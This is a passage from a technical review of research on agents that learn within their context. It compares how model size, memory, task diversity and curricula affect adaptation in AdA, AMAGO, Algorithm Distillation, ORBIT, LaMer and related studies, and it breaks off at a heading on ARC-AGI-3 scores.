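Other features of a task pool matter besides its size. In another experiment, the team kept the same kinds of goals, rules and objects but placed every task in one empty room, which removed the difficulty of navigation. To keep the number of tasks similar, it used 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects instead of 4,000 different worlds. It then trained agents of several sizes for 23 billion steps and tested each on new tasks of the same kind as its training tasks.

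In the empty room, scores rose with model size up to 42 million Transformer parameters and then fell. With many terrains, they kept rising up to 75 million, the largest size tested. The team concludes that a simple environment can prevent larger models from being useful.

However, the agents had different teachers. Those trained on many terrains imitated the standard teacher from the scaling experiments. Those trained in the empty room imitated the last teacher in a line of more than six generations, which began with agents trained in an earlier version of XLand. The team acknowledges that it cannot separate the teacher's effect from the terrain's, and calls the results only indicative.

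The decline in the empty room also depends on a single model, with 57 million parameters, the largest the team tested there. The team trained each size only once, so the decline could be noise. It appears at both the median and the 20th percentile, which is some reassurance, but both results come from the same run. It is reasonable to conclude that larger models gained less in the empty room, but it remains uncertain whether they got worse.

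### Choosing which tasks to train on

Many tasks in a pool of billions are useless for training at any given moment because they are too hard or too easy. The agent has little to learn from a task on which it never earns a reward, and nothing left to learn from one that is too easy. DeepMind compared uniform sampling, which picks tasks at random, with two automatic curricula that select tasks near the limit of what the agent can do.

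No-op filtering tests each candidate task before the agent trains on it. The current agent and a "no-op" policy that does nothing each play ten one-trial episodes. A task passes if the agent does not do well too often, its scores vary, and they differ enough from the no-op policy's scores. In the published settings, "too often" means earning reward for at least 40% of the trial in more than five of the ten episodes. If the task passes, the agent trains on it for 30 episodes before moving to another.

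Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps an archive of 1,000 promising tasks. A fifth of the time, the agent trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise it tries a new task, which replaces the least promising one in the archive if it looks more useful. Ideally, the measure of usefulness would be regret, the difference between what the agent earns and the most it could earn, but the best possible reward is unknown. The team uses the agent's prediction errors instead:

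$$\text{fitness}\;\approx\;\text{average of }\;\big|\,r_t+\gamma\,v_{t+1}-v_t\,\big|,$$

where r is the reward, v is the agent's estimate of future reward and γ is the discount factor. The average covers only the last trial. Errors are naturally large on early trials, while the agent is still exploring, but large errors on the last trial suggest that it has not yet mastered the task. The team also adjusts the scores for the number of trials, because last-trial errors tend to be larger in short episodes and these would otherwise fill the archive.

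Agents trained with either curriculum did much better than those trained with uniform sampling, on the first trial and on later ones. They also learned faster for a given amount of computation. PLR did better than no-op filtering, especially when the agent had many trials. This may be because no-op filtering selects tasks based on the agent's performance on a single trial, whereas PLR selects them based on the errors that remain after the agent has adapted. No-op filtering could therefore still select a task that the agent fails at first but always solves by its third trial, although more training on that task would do little to improve adaptation.

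Both curricula selected simpler tasks early in training and later more complex ones, such as tasks with more rules, although neither aims for difficulty as such. The tasks that shape the inner learner therefore depend on the curriculum and the agent's ability, so two agents of different sizes may learn from different tasks even when the pool is the same.

### How the axes depend on one another

The team cautions against comparing results across its experiments, because each used a different configuration.

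| What varied | Transformer parameters | Task pool | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6M to 265M | 25 billion | 75 billion |
| Memory length | 23M | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Trials and memory | 23M | 200 million | 50 billion |
| Task pool and model size | 23M and 75M | 200 million and 25 billion | 25 billion |
| Terrain and model size | 6M to 75M | about 200 million | 23 billion |

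In each of the three experiments that varied two factors at once, the benefit of one depended on the other. Extra parameters helped more with a larger task pool, and probably also with varied terrain. Lengthening memory by spacing out the stored steps, which kept the number of stored activations the same, did not help agents trained with six trials but did help those trained with more. If increasing one factor brings no improvement, another factor may therefore be limiting the agent.

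The slopes measured for AdA could be too low for the same reason. All five experiments in the table used no-op filtering, although PLR produced better adaptation. The size experiment used at most six training trials and an 1,800-step memory, so larger models were not trained on longer episodes. The memory experiments used a small model and the small task pool. The team did not test whether larger models make better use of long memory or gain more from training on 24 trials, and it did not increase size, memory, trials and task variety together.

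## Later agents trained on many simulated environments

AdA's results come from one team working in a closed-source simulator. Other groups have trained adaptive agents either as AdA was trained, by having the agent act in simulated environments and reinforcing whatever earns more reward, or by teaching the agent to predict the actions in recordings of other agents' play. The first method may never produce an agent that learns well in context, while the second depends on what the recordings contain.

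### Learning by acting

*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) describes an open-source agent similar in design to AdA, but designed to have a longer memory and planning horizon while keeping the training of large networks stable. Earlier agents of this kind nearly always used a discount factor of 0.99 or less, which limits planning to around 100 steps. AMAGO learns with several discount factors at once and usually acts on one of at least 0.999. At 0.999, a reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value, compared with 5% at AdA's 0.99. The longer horizon removes one possible reason why AdA did not explore more when it had more trials ahead.

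AMAGO's memory usually covers everything since the agent began the task. Grigsby and colleagues tuned the agent on one environment from POPGym, a set of memory problems, and reused the settings on 38 others. It got the best results of any agent up to then. Because the compared agents differed in network, memory and training method, we can't tell from these results how much the longer memory contributed. Grigsby and colleagues also note that current benchmarks do not always need so much memory, and extending it further could not help on those that don't.

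A year later, members of the same group turned to the range of training tasks. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) distinguish tasks, such as different video games, from variants of a task, such as different levels of one game. New tasks can have rewards on different scales, which creates a difficulty that has little to do with adaptation. If one game gives about 1,000 points and another about 1, a 10% error in the network's estimate of future reward produces the usual squared error of 10,000 in the first game and 0.01 in the second. Outer training then concentrates almost entirely on the first.

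AMAGO-2 replaces the squared error with a classification loss that penalises a 10% error about equally in both games. It also imitates only past actions that it estimates to be better than its usual choice, regardless of how much better. To test whether reward scales were the problem, the team multiplied the rewards of one of five games by 100 and divided those of another by 10. Agents with the usual objectives still learned the first game but failed to improve in the other four. The rescaling harmed AMAGO-2 much less.

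Training on a wider range of tasks may therefore worsen performance because the tasks compete during outer training, even if the extra variety would help the inner learner. XLand's tasks all give reward in the same way, so they probably competed less when AdA was trained. Grigsby and colleagues argue that competition begins with far fewer tasks than an agent would need to train on before it could adapt to entirely new ones.

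The agents in AMAGO-2 improved only modestly with experience. One agent, with a 24-million-parameter Transformer and a 768-step memory, trained on all 16 video games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. On levels it had never played, it did better on its second attempt than on its first, mainly in games where it could see only part of the level. The researchers also split 68 grid-world tasks from the BabyAI benchmark into training and test sets and gave agents a 512-step memory and two attempts at each layout. The first attempt helped on only a small number of tasks.

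On the 45 training tasks in Meta-World, a set of 50 robot-arm tasks, AMAGO-2 more than doubled the success rate of the original RL² agent with the same amount of experience. The team considers it unrealistic to expect an agent to learn from only 45 tasks how to adapt to the five held-out ones.

An earlier experiment, in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022), came closer to varying task diversity alone. It trained agents for 100 million steps on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 Procgen levels.

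| Average reward on training levels | 100 levels | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on all levels | 9.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Memory may become more useful once there are too many levels to memorise, but that would not explain why RL² did so badly on the 100 levels that ordinary training handled best. Each figure comes from a single agent, so the low score may be a poor run. The rewards are also from training levels, so they do not show whether the agents adapted better to new ones.

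*ReLIC* (2024) describes an agent that adapts to new simulated surroundings using up to 64,000 steps of visual experience, about 15 times AdA's longest memory. The agent needed changes to both the training updates and the attention mechanism. As in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning emerged only when the training data were too varied for the network to memorise, so the team varied the arrangement of objects in each scene. The result shows that outer training can produce an agent that uses very long contexts, but a single upper limit does not show that adaptation improves each time the context is extended. The team also tested only a few environments.

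### How predicting actions can reproduce learning

The second route began with Algorithm Distillation, the method of Laskin and colleagues. The transformer's training does not reward it for doing well, so it may seem odd that it learns to improve. The improvement arises in three steps:

1. The transformer receives several trials from a recording of an ordinary agent learning one task, and learns to predict that agent's next action, good or bad.
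2. To predict well, the transformer must work out what the task is and how much the agent has learned so far. The recorded agent was still improving, so the most accurate prediction is usually of slightly better play than the context contains.
3. Training stops, and the frozen transformer starts a new task with an empty context. It plays like a beginner. Its own actions and rewards then fill the context, which comes to resemble the early part of a recording, so the transformer predicts, and takes, somewhat better actions.

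For example, suppose the recorded agents began by reaching a hidden goal in 10% of trials and improved by 10 percentage points every 20 trials. If the context holds 20 trials with a success rate of about 30%, the transformer's best prediction for the next 20 is actions that succeed in about 40% of them. Those trials then enter the context, and the predicted success rate rises to 50%. If the context held only part of one trial, the transformer would have little evidence that the agent was improving and could imitate only its current level.

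Laskin and colleagues report that the transformer learned from less experience than the algorithm it imitated. This is plausible because the algorithm started every task from scratch, while the transformer had already trained on many related tasks and might need only one reward to locate a goal.

The method's weakness is that a network can learn to predict actions without learning whether they were good. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* that networks trained this way cannot learn an action's value, and so may repeat poor actions from their own context. They suggest adding an estimate of each action's value, which agents that learn by acting often already have.

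### Recorded learning in an open version of XLand

XLand-MiniGrid is an open-source grid-world with goals and hidden rules modelled on those of XLand. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) published *XLand-100B*, a set of recordings of agents learning 28,876 of its tasks, some with as many as nine rules. The recordings contain about 113 billion steps and took 50,000 GPU-hours to collect. The team argued that earlier research had used tasks too simple to reveal any scaling law. Even on the simple task of finding two squares on a 9 × 9 grid, Algorithm Distillation needed about 2,000 combinations of goals, nearly a third of all those possible, before an agent began to adapt to unseen ones.

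Nikulin and colleagues trained Algorithm Distillation on these recordings and on a simpler set of 10,000 tasks without rules, using context lengths from 512 to 4,096. They then gave the agents 500 trials (which they call episodes) on each of 1,024 new tasks. Average reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.40 for agents trained on the simpler set. Agents trained on the larger set reached a similar level faster, perhaps because their training tasks were more varied. Nikulin and colleagues don't conclude in the main text which context length worked best.

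The agents thus adapted to held-out tasks, but not very well. The agents in the recordings had averaged about 0.9 by the end of their own training. Even on training tasks, Algorithm Distillation did worse as the number of rules grew. The inner learner may therefore fall far behind the algorithm it imitates on complex tasks, even if it learns faster on simple ones.

Some of this weakness may come from the recordings. Each is about 122,000 steps long, so if a context holds consecutive steps, even the longest context covers only about 3% of a recording and contains little improvement to imitate. Many of the recorded agents had also trained on other tasks beforehand and earned high rewards from the start, which the team acknowledges could have hurt performance.

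The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which predicts the best action instead of the next recorded one, failed to adapt even on the simplest tasks. Nikulin and colleagues link this to the agent's limited view, a five-by-five patch of squares. DPT treats its context as an unordered collection of steps, which probably makes it hard to work out where the agent has been and what lies outside its view.

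The dataset has 32 recordings for each task, so a researcher could test the effect of task diversity without changing the amount of data. Nikulin and colleagues suggest comparing one recording from each of about 29,000 tasks with all 32 from about 900 tasks.

### Where adaptation from recordings failed

Schmied and colleagues kept the agent's past experience in an external store instead of lengthening its context. The agent retrieved passages that resembled its current situation and came from successful trials. They first tested it in dark rooms with a hidden goal, training on 80 goal positions and holding out 20. In a 10 × 10 room, the agent became nearly optimal over 40 trials with a context of only 50 steps. Algorithm Distillation and DPT had contexts two trials long but did worse, especially in larger rooms. After training on 100 mazes, the retrieval agent was the only one to improve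 over repeated trials in new mazes, although it reached a reward of only about 0.4, compared with 0.65 in the training mazes.

In more complex environments, no agent improved from trial to trial on any set of held-out tasks. The team held out five of 50 Meta-World tasks, five of 16 tasks in a second set of robot simulations, and four of the 16 Procgen games. The retrieval agent had the highest average scores, which readers could easily mistake for better adaptation if a study reported only averages.

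Schmied and colleagues give several possible reasons. The agent can see everything relevant in these environments, so memory may add little. The training sets held only 11 to 45 tasks, which may be too few. In the dark rooms, an agent needs memory to succeed, but it may be copying a successful route from its context. Success there is therefore not clear evidence of a general learning procedure.

AMAGO-2 did improve on its second attempt at unseen Procgen levels. Learning by acting may work better, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the training method. AMAGO-2 played harder versions of the games, some of which hid part of the level, and it had trained on all 16 games.

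### More domains and demonstrations

Researchers next trained agents on more kinds of task at once. *Vintix* (2025) applied Algorithm Distillation across several domains and did well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched to a form of DPT that can represent several good actions in the same situation. Their network has 928 million parameters and a context of 4,096 steps. They trained it on 209 tasks in 10 domains, including robot control, driving and managing heating systems, and held out another 46 tasks.

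The team tested the agent in two ways. In a prompted test, the context holds demonstrations by an expert. In a cold start, the context is empty and the agent has to gather its own evidence. A score of 0% matches the performance of random play, and 100% matches the expert's.

With 2,500 steps of demonstrations, the agent scored between 78% and 102% on held-out tasks in four of the domains. It scored 4, 17 and 63 percentage points higher than the original Vintix in three domains they shared. These gains cannot be attributed to any one kind of scale, because the training method, the amount of data and the number of tasks all changed.

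Polubarov and colleagues also varied the length of the demonstrations from 500 to 4,000 steps while keeping the agent fixed. Held-out scores rose with longer demonstrations in three domains and stayed about the same in the other seven. In those seven, the agent may have identified the task within the first 500 steps, or it may have barely needed the demonstrations.

The cold-start results have the same ambiguity. In eight of the ten domains, the agent did about as well on held-out tasks without demonstrations as with them. It may explore well, or the skills stored in its weights may already suit the new tasks. On training tasks in four domains, it nearly matched the expert from the first trial, which leaves almost no room for adaptation.

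The Meta-World results separate the two possibilities better. Without demonstrations, the agent scored 85% on the 45 training tasks when the goals were in new positions. But on the five held-out tasks, it did clearly worse without demonstrations than with them. It could adapt to a new variant of a familiar task but had more trouble working out how to do an unfamiliar one. The team concludes that such agents are good at using information but still have a limited ability to explore for it.

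The agent also cannot transfer to an entirely new domain, because each group of tasks has its own input and output layers, shaped to fit its observations and actions. A robot or game of a different kind would have no trained layers. More parameters or a longer context would not remove this restriction.

### Model size in LDM-v0

Unlike the experiments above, *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, June 2026) varies model size over a wide range. It uses a transformer called LDM-v0, trained on data from about 3,000 environments in 146 software libraries, including robotics, trading, cybersecurity and video games. For each environment, Kulak trained several ordinary agents and kept the best. LDM-v0 then learned to predict the action that the finished agent would take, given up to 2,048 steps of history.

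The main model, with 308 million parameters, reached at least 80% of the reference agent's performance on more than 1,600 environments and matched it on about 1,000. Kulak also trained models with 32 million, 70 million and 736 million parameters. The share of environments on which a model reached the 80% mark rose substantially from 32 million to 308 million parameters, then appeared to level off.

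The plateau may have come from the largest model's smaller training batches, which give noisier updates. Limited GPU memory meant it processed 384 sequences per training step instead of 1,024. That model may also have had too little data. Polubarov and colleagues cite a finding that language models do best with about 20 tokens per parameter. LDM-v0 uses one token per recorded step, so its 9.3 billion steps amount to about 30 tokens per parameter for the 308-million-parameter model and 13 for the largest. The 20-token ratio may not apply to recorded play, and Kulak says more experiments are needed to describe the scaling properly.

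Whatever caused the plateau, the curve measures how many policies a network can store rather than how well it adapts. LDM-v0 had trained on nearly all of the environments. They often look different from one another, so the network can recognise one and carry out the policy stored for it. A larger network can store more policies, just as Kirsch and colleagues' larger image classifiers could fit more tasks.

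The scoring would also hide any adaptation. LDM-v0 kept its memory over ten trials in each environment, but the reported score averages all ten. A model that improved steadily from 0.6 to 1 would score the same as one that earned 0.8 throughout.

Kulak aimed to test whether one network could reproduce many behaviours, and leaves open whether LDM-v0 learned strategies that transfer. The paper also notes that some libraries contain many closely related tasks, so the 3,000 environments may be much less diverse than one would expect from their number. Run and Ding likewise distinguish modelling large collections of recorded play from true adaptation at test time.

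### Randomly generated decision problems

A more direct way to increase diversity is to generate problems at random, as AnyMDP and OmniRL do. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), OmniRL's training problems have a limited set of states and actions, with random rules for which state follows each action and how much reward it gives. For example, a problem with five states and three actions would have 15 state–action pairs, each with its own reward and its own odds of leading to each state. The state names carry no information about the rules, so an agent has to learn a new problem's rules by trying actions.

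This gives a network much less to memorise than a collection of games does. The prior is also very wide, so an agent may need more trials before it can act well. A test that allowed only a few trials might therefore make diversity look harmful when it is beneficial.

OmniRL adapts through its context alone, and *ICR-RL* describes it as effective. But it handles only discrete states and actions, and its problems contain no images or objects. *ICR-RL* also criticises the massive amount of specialised training it requires. Good performance on such problems would be evidence that OmniRL has a general learning procedure, but not that the procedure works in a world like XLand.

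### What each study varied

The table lists the studies by the kind of scale each most directly concerns. None of them both varies model size alone and measures how much agents gain from experience on held-out tasks, so none independently replicates AdA's result for model size.

| Study | Axis varied | Range | Did adaptation to held-out tasks rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulak (LDM-v0) | Model size | 32M to 736M parameters | Not measured; scores on training environments rose, then levelled off |
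| Grigsby and colleagues (AMAGO) | Memory and planning horizon, with a new training method | Memory of the whole task; discount of 0.999 or more | Effect of memory not isolated in the POPGym comparison |
| *ReLIC* | Memory length | Up to 64,000 steps | Adaptation occurred, given varied training data |
| Schmied and colleagues | Retrieval instead of a longer context | 50-step context against 200 to 2,000 steps | Yes in grid-worlds and mazes; no adaptation in robotics or Procgen |
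| *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* | Number of levels | 100 to 10,000 | Not shown; RL² rewards on training levels rose |
| Laskin and colleagues | Number of goal combinations | Threshold at about 2,000 | Yes, adaptation began around the threshold |
| Nikulin and colleagues | Task set and context length | 10,000 simple or 28,876 mixed tasks; contexts of 512 to 4,096 | Similar final level, reached faster with the mixed tasks |
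| Grigsby and colleagues (AMAGO-2) | Training objective on mixed tasks | 5 to 68 tasks or games | Second attempts improved on new Procgen levels, but on few BabyAI tasks |
| Polubarov and colleagues | Length of demonstrations | 500 to 4,000 steps | Yes in three domains; flat in seven |

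## Language models trained to learn across repeated attempts

Most of the agents described so far had to learn everything from their training tasks, including how to interpret what they observe. A pretrained language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of text, so it knows many common games, can follow written rules and can reason in words about why an attempt failed. It can also learn to some extent from examples in its context. However, pretraining does not reward a model for trying something uncertain now in order to do better later. The reinforcement learning that usually follows does not either, because it scores each attempt separately.

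### Exploration without special training

Bandit problems test exploration directly. Suppose one arm gives a reward with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.7. A player tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average reward. In 15% of episodes, the better arm fails on its first pull and the worse one succeeds. The worse arm's average then stays above the better arm's average of zero, so the player never goes back to the better arm. To avoid this, the player has to sometimes pull the arm that looks worse.

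Language models without special training do not reliably learn across repeated attempts. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, cite eight studies from 2024 and 2025 and describe the models' exploration as often brittle or inconsistent. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, cite one of these studies, by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, as finding that models do not explore robustly without substantial help. The eight studies predate the models of 2026, which may explore better.

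### Why rewarding three attempts makes exploration pay

Lin and colleagues propose a training method called ORBIT, which changes what earns reward. The model plays the same instance of a game three times, with its earlier attempts in its context, and earns one point for each success. (Both papers call a single attempt an "episode".)

A hypothetical maze illustrates the effect. The goal is at the end of one of four corridors, each equally likely. In each attempt, the player has time either to follow one corridor to the end or to look into three without reaching the goal. The table gives the chance of success on each attempt.

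| Strategy | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a corridor at random every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Repeat a success, otherwise try a new corridor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Look first, then go to the goal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If only the first attempt counts, looking first is the worst strategy, and the other two are equally good. If all three count, looking first is the best.

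To turn this total into a training signal, ORBIT has the model play four series of three attempts on the same instance, then subtracts the group's average score from each series' score. If the four series earn 0, 1, 1 and 2 points, the average is 1. Training then makes every action in the best series more likely, including the exploratory moves in its failed first attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat that attempt as a failure. The method is crude because it also reinforces any wasted moves in a successful series. Unlike AdA's discounted objective, however, it gives all three attempts equal weight.

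### Results on two new games

Lin and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The five training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed but hidden tendencies. Each game had 512 instances, and training lasted only 100 weight updates.

The team then tested the model on 256 instances each of Maze and Mastermind, which it had not played in training. In Maze, the player sees only the four neighbouring squares and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, the player has three guesses at a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, the player learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. The team allowed only three attempts because the whole history had to fit in a context of 32,768 tokens.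 In training, a series of attempts that exceeded this limit received no reward.

| Success on the third attempt | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 22% | 27% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| After ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

After ORBIT training, the success rate rose with each attempt in both games. Ordinary training, which used the same training games but rewarded single attempts, did modestly better than the original model on early attempts, then levelled off or got worse. With 256 instances, each figure in the table has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. ORBIT's lead over ordinary training is therefore very clear in Mastermind but less certain in Maze, and the apparent harm from ordinary training in Mastermind could be due to chance.

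The context limit may account for part of ORBIT's lead. ORBIT penalised models that ran out of context over three attempts, while single-attempt training did not reward leaving room for later attempts. Some of the single-attempt model's failures on later attempts could therefore come from long answers rather than poor learning.

A rising success rate is also weak evidence of learning, because it can rise even if the model learns nothing from its failures. If a model wins 25% of its fresh attempts and repeats any winning code or route, its success rate will rise to 44% on the second attempt and 58% on the third. Lin and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that ORBIT taught the model to do more than repeat its wins. In one maze, the model described its two failed routes in its reasoning, chose a different one and reached the goal. The team also counted how many new states (such as unvisited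 squares) the model reached after failing.

| New states reached | Second attempt, after one failure | Third attempt, after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| After ORBIT | 4.69 | 1.48 |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the increase on the second attempt, so the amount of exploration probably contributes less to ORBIT's advantage than where it explores or how well it uses the results. The comparison is rough because each model failed on a different set of instances.

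ORBIT won 59% of third attempts at Mastermind, whereas a perfect player would win them all. There are only 120 possible codes. Even a perfect player would win less than half of first attempts, which allow only three guesses, but the six guesses in the first two attempts are enough to work out the code.

After ORBIT training, the larger Qwen3-14B roughly matched GPT-5.2 on average across the two games. The team ran GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025 that has since been superseded, with high reasoning effort. On these games, a small amount of targeted training was enough for a relatively small model to roughly match a leading general-purpose one.

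Five games were enough for ORBIT, while the small supervised experiments needed thousands of tasks before a general method appeared. Pretraining may already have given the model much of its ability to learn in context, leaving ORBIT to teach it when to use that ability. The test games were also more familiar than a new XLand task, because the prompt explains the basic rules and the player has to discover only a map or a code. Wordle, one of the training games, gives almost the same kind of feedback as Mastermind.

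### Three model sizes

Lin and colleagues also trained versions with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Success on the third attempt improved the most with size, followed by success on the second. First-attempt success improved only modestly, and the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse on the first attempt than a smaller one. The team suggests that larger models may use the first attempt to gather information for later ones.

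This is the closest match so far to AdA's result, where size also helped more on later trials. It is a useful partial replication because it uses a different kind of network and different tasks. But the evidence for a trend is weak, because there are only three model sizes and two test games, and the largest model is only 3.5 times the size of the smallest, compared with 44 times for AdA.

For each model size, the team reported the version from the point in training with the highest third-attempt success, apparently on the test games themselves. Picking the best of several noisy scores overstates third-attempt success more than first-attempt success, so it exaggerates the gain from experience, though not necessarily the effect of size. The comparison also covers only models after ORBIT training, so larger models may have been better at using their context from the start, rather than benefiting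 more from the training.

### Similar training on mostly familiar tasks

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a similar method, LaMer. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, then tries again with the reflection and the earlier attempt in its context. The series ends at the first success. LaMer discounts the reward by a factor of 0.6 for each additional attempt, so success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third.

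This factor controls how much exploration is rewarded. In the four-corridor maze, looking first would earn 0.6, and trying a new corridor each time would earn 0.49 on average. If the factor were below about 0.38, looking first would earn less than trying corridors. The best value depended on the task. Results on Minesweeper were better at 0.9, while 0.6 worked best on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and on Webshop, a simulated shopping site.

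The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method on each task. It shows the percentage of instances solved within one, two or three attempts.

| Task | Training | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
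| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt in Minesweeper and Webshop, where some information is hidden, but not in Sokoban, where the player sees the whole puzzle. One would expect this pattern if the model gives up some immediate success to gather information, a tradeoff that AdA did not show.

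These percentages cannot fall as attempts are added, unlike ORBIT's scores for each separate attempt. Even so, of the Minesweeper boards that LaMer failed on the first attempt, it solved 40% on the second, compared with 6% for ordinary training. Some of this gap may come from variety alone, because a model that plays differently each time has more chances to succeed by luck. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary training made the model's play more repetitive, while LaMer preserved more of its original variety.

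The team also varied what the model kept in memory. With only the record of earlier attempts, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. With only its written reflections, it solved 56.4%, slightly more than with both. Reflections alone also beat the combination in Minesweeper (80.5% against 74.4%) and Webshop (92.8% against 89.1%). A short summary can therefore be more useful than a longer record, so more memory does not always improve adaptation.

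The two kinds of training used the same number of attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long because each attempt could start only after the previous one finished.

Most of LaMer's tests used the kinds of task it was trained on. The results in the table come from the three training environments, and LaMer kept its lead on harder versions with more boxes or mines. On the hardest boards, it led by about 10 points in Sokoban but only 5 in Minesweeper, where its lead was 19 at the original difficulty.

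LaMer's best test of new tasks used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model was trained on four types of chore and tested on two others, cooling an object and moving two objects. Its success rates on these were 81.0% and 50.2%, against 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training. However, the training chores included heating an object and moving one object, so the new types closely resembled familiar ones. ORBIT's test on entirely new games was more demanding.

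### Environments, tasks and repeated attempts in training

ORBIT and LaMer each trained on only a few environments. Whether more would help depends on what counts as variety. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) define a new task as a change of goal or starting conditions, and a new environment as a change in the rules of interaction. They argue that agents need many environments because an agent must work out how the world behaves when its rules change, but they don't measure how much environment diversity helps.

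He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure them. They trained language models to use tools, and varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of training attempts per combination of task and environment (which they call trajectories). They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks and fitted

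$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty,$$

where D is the amount of one kind of data and L∞ is the floor. The table gives the exponents for Qwen3-8B on mathematics and coding, with the reduction in loss above the floor that each one implies.

| What increases tenfold | Exponent α | Reduction in loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| Attempts per combination | 0.11 | 22% |

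The order was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, training algorithm and task type. The benefits also depended on each other, since adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments. Something similar may apply to AdA, whose larger task pool also contained more worlds and games.

The exponents are hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. In preliminary runs on the same model and type of task, increasing the number of environments from 64 to 256 raised the success rate from 28.1% to 31.2%, whereas the fitted exponent and the reported floor of 0.10 predict a rise to about 47%. In the same runs, quadrupling the number of tasks to its standard setting added about 3 points and quadrupling the number of attempts added about 5, so environments had no clearly larger effect than the other two. Unless differences in settings explain these discrepancies,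 the exponents deserve little weight.

The mathematics and coding environments are also less varied than they sound, because they are all versions of one Python tool server. For example, one version may keep variables between calls, while another cuts off long output.

A simpler comparison by He and colleagues gives better evidence for variety. They kept the number of environments at 64 but changed how many software projects those environments covered. The model solved 18.0% of problems from unseen projects after training on 64 versions of one project, and 26.1% after training on eight versions of each of eight projects. The same change with phone-style apps raised success from 28.1% to 36.5%. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that more diverse training data helped more on unfamiliar tool-use tasks than a larger quantity of data did, even when the diverse set was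 a quarter of the size.

None of these results measures adaptation across attempts. He and colleagues measure the success rate on held-out tasks after training. Their repeated attempts are separate samples for outer training, and the model does not carry what it learned from one to the next. It may adapt within an attempt, for example by noticing that a tool cuts off its output, but the success rate does not separate this from skill already stored in the weights. Their exponent of 0.30 for model size, fitted to six models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, does not separate the two either.

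By Zhang and colleagues' definition, ORBIT's training set contains five environments (its games) with 512 tasks in each. If the dependence between tasks and environments also holds for learning across attempts, adding games should improve adaptation much more than adding tasks within the same five. This would be useful to test. Lin and colleagues call using more games, and more varied ones, a natural next step, but they did not vary the number of games in their experiments.

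## How current language models learn within their context

ORBIT trained small open models to learn across attempts, but outsiders can test the leading commercial models only as finished systems. Such tests can show how well a current model learns within its context, but not which kind of scale accounts for differences between versions, because developers may change a model's size, data and training all at once.

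### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how efficiently people and AI systems learn something new. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. A language model receives each frame as text, with little more instruction than to win the game.

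The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1. Taking twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25%. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, which would earn 4%. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A model that finishes the first three of five levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline each time, scores 10% for the game.

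Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 other games, which are private. The foundation designed these to be harder than the public games and different from them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to in-context adaptation, because a commercial model does not change its weights while it plays and can carry what it discovers about a new game to later moves only through its context. But the score also reflects skills the model already had, such as planning a route or guessing what a game designer intended. The benchmark has no separate first-trial and later-trial scores that would distinguish adaptation from these skills.

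### The scores in 2026

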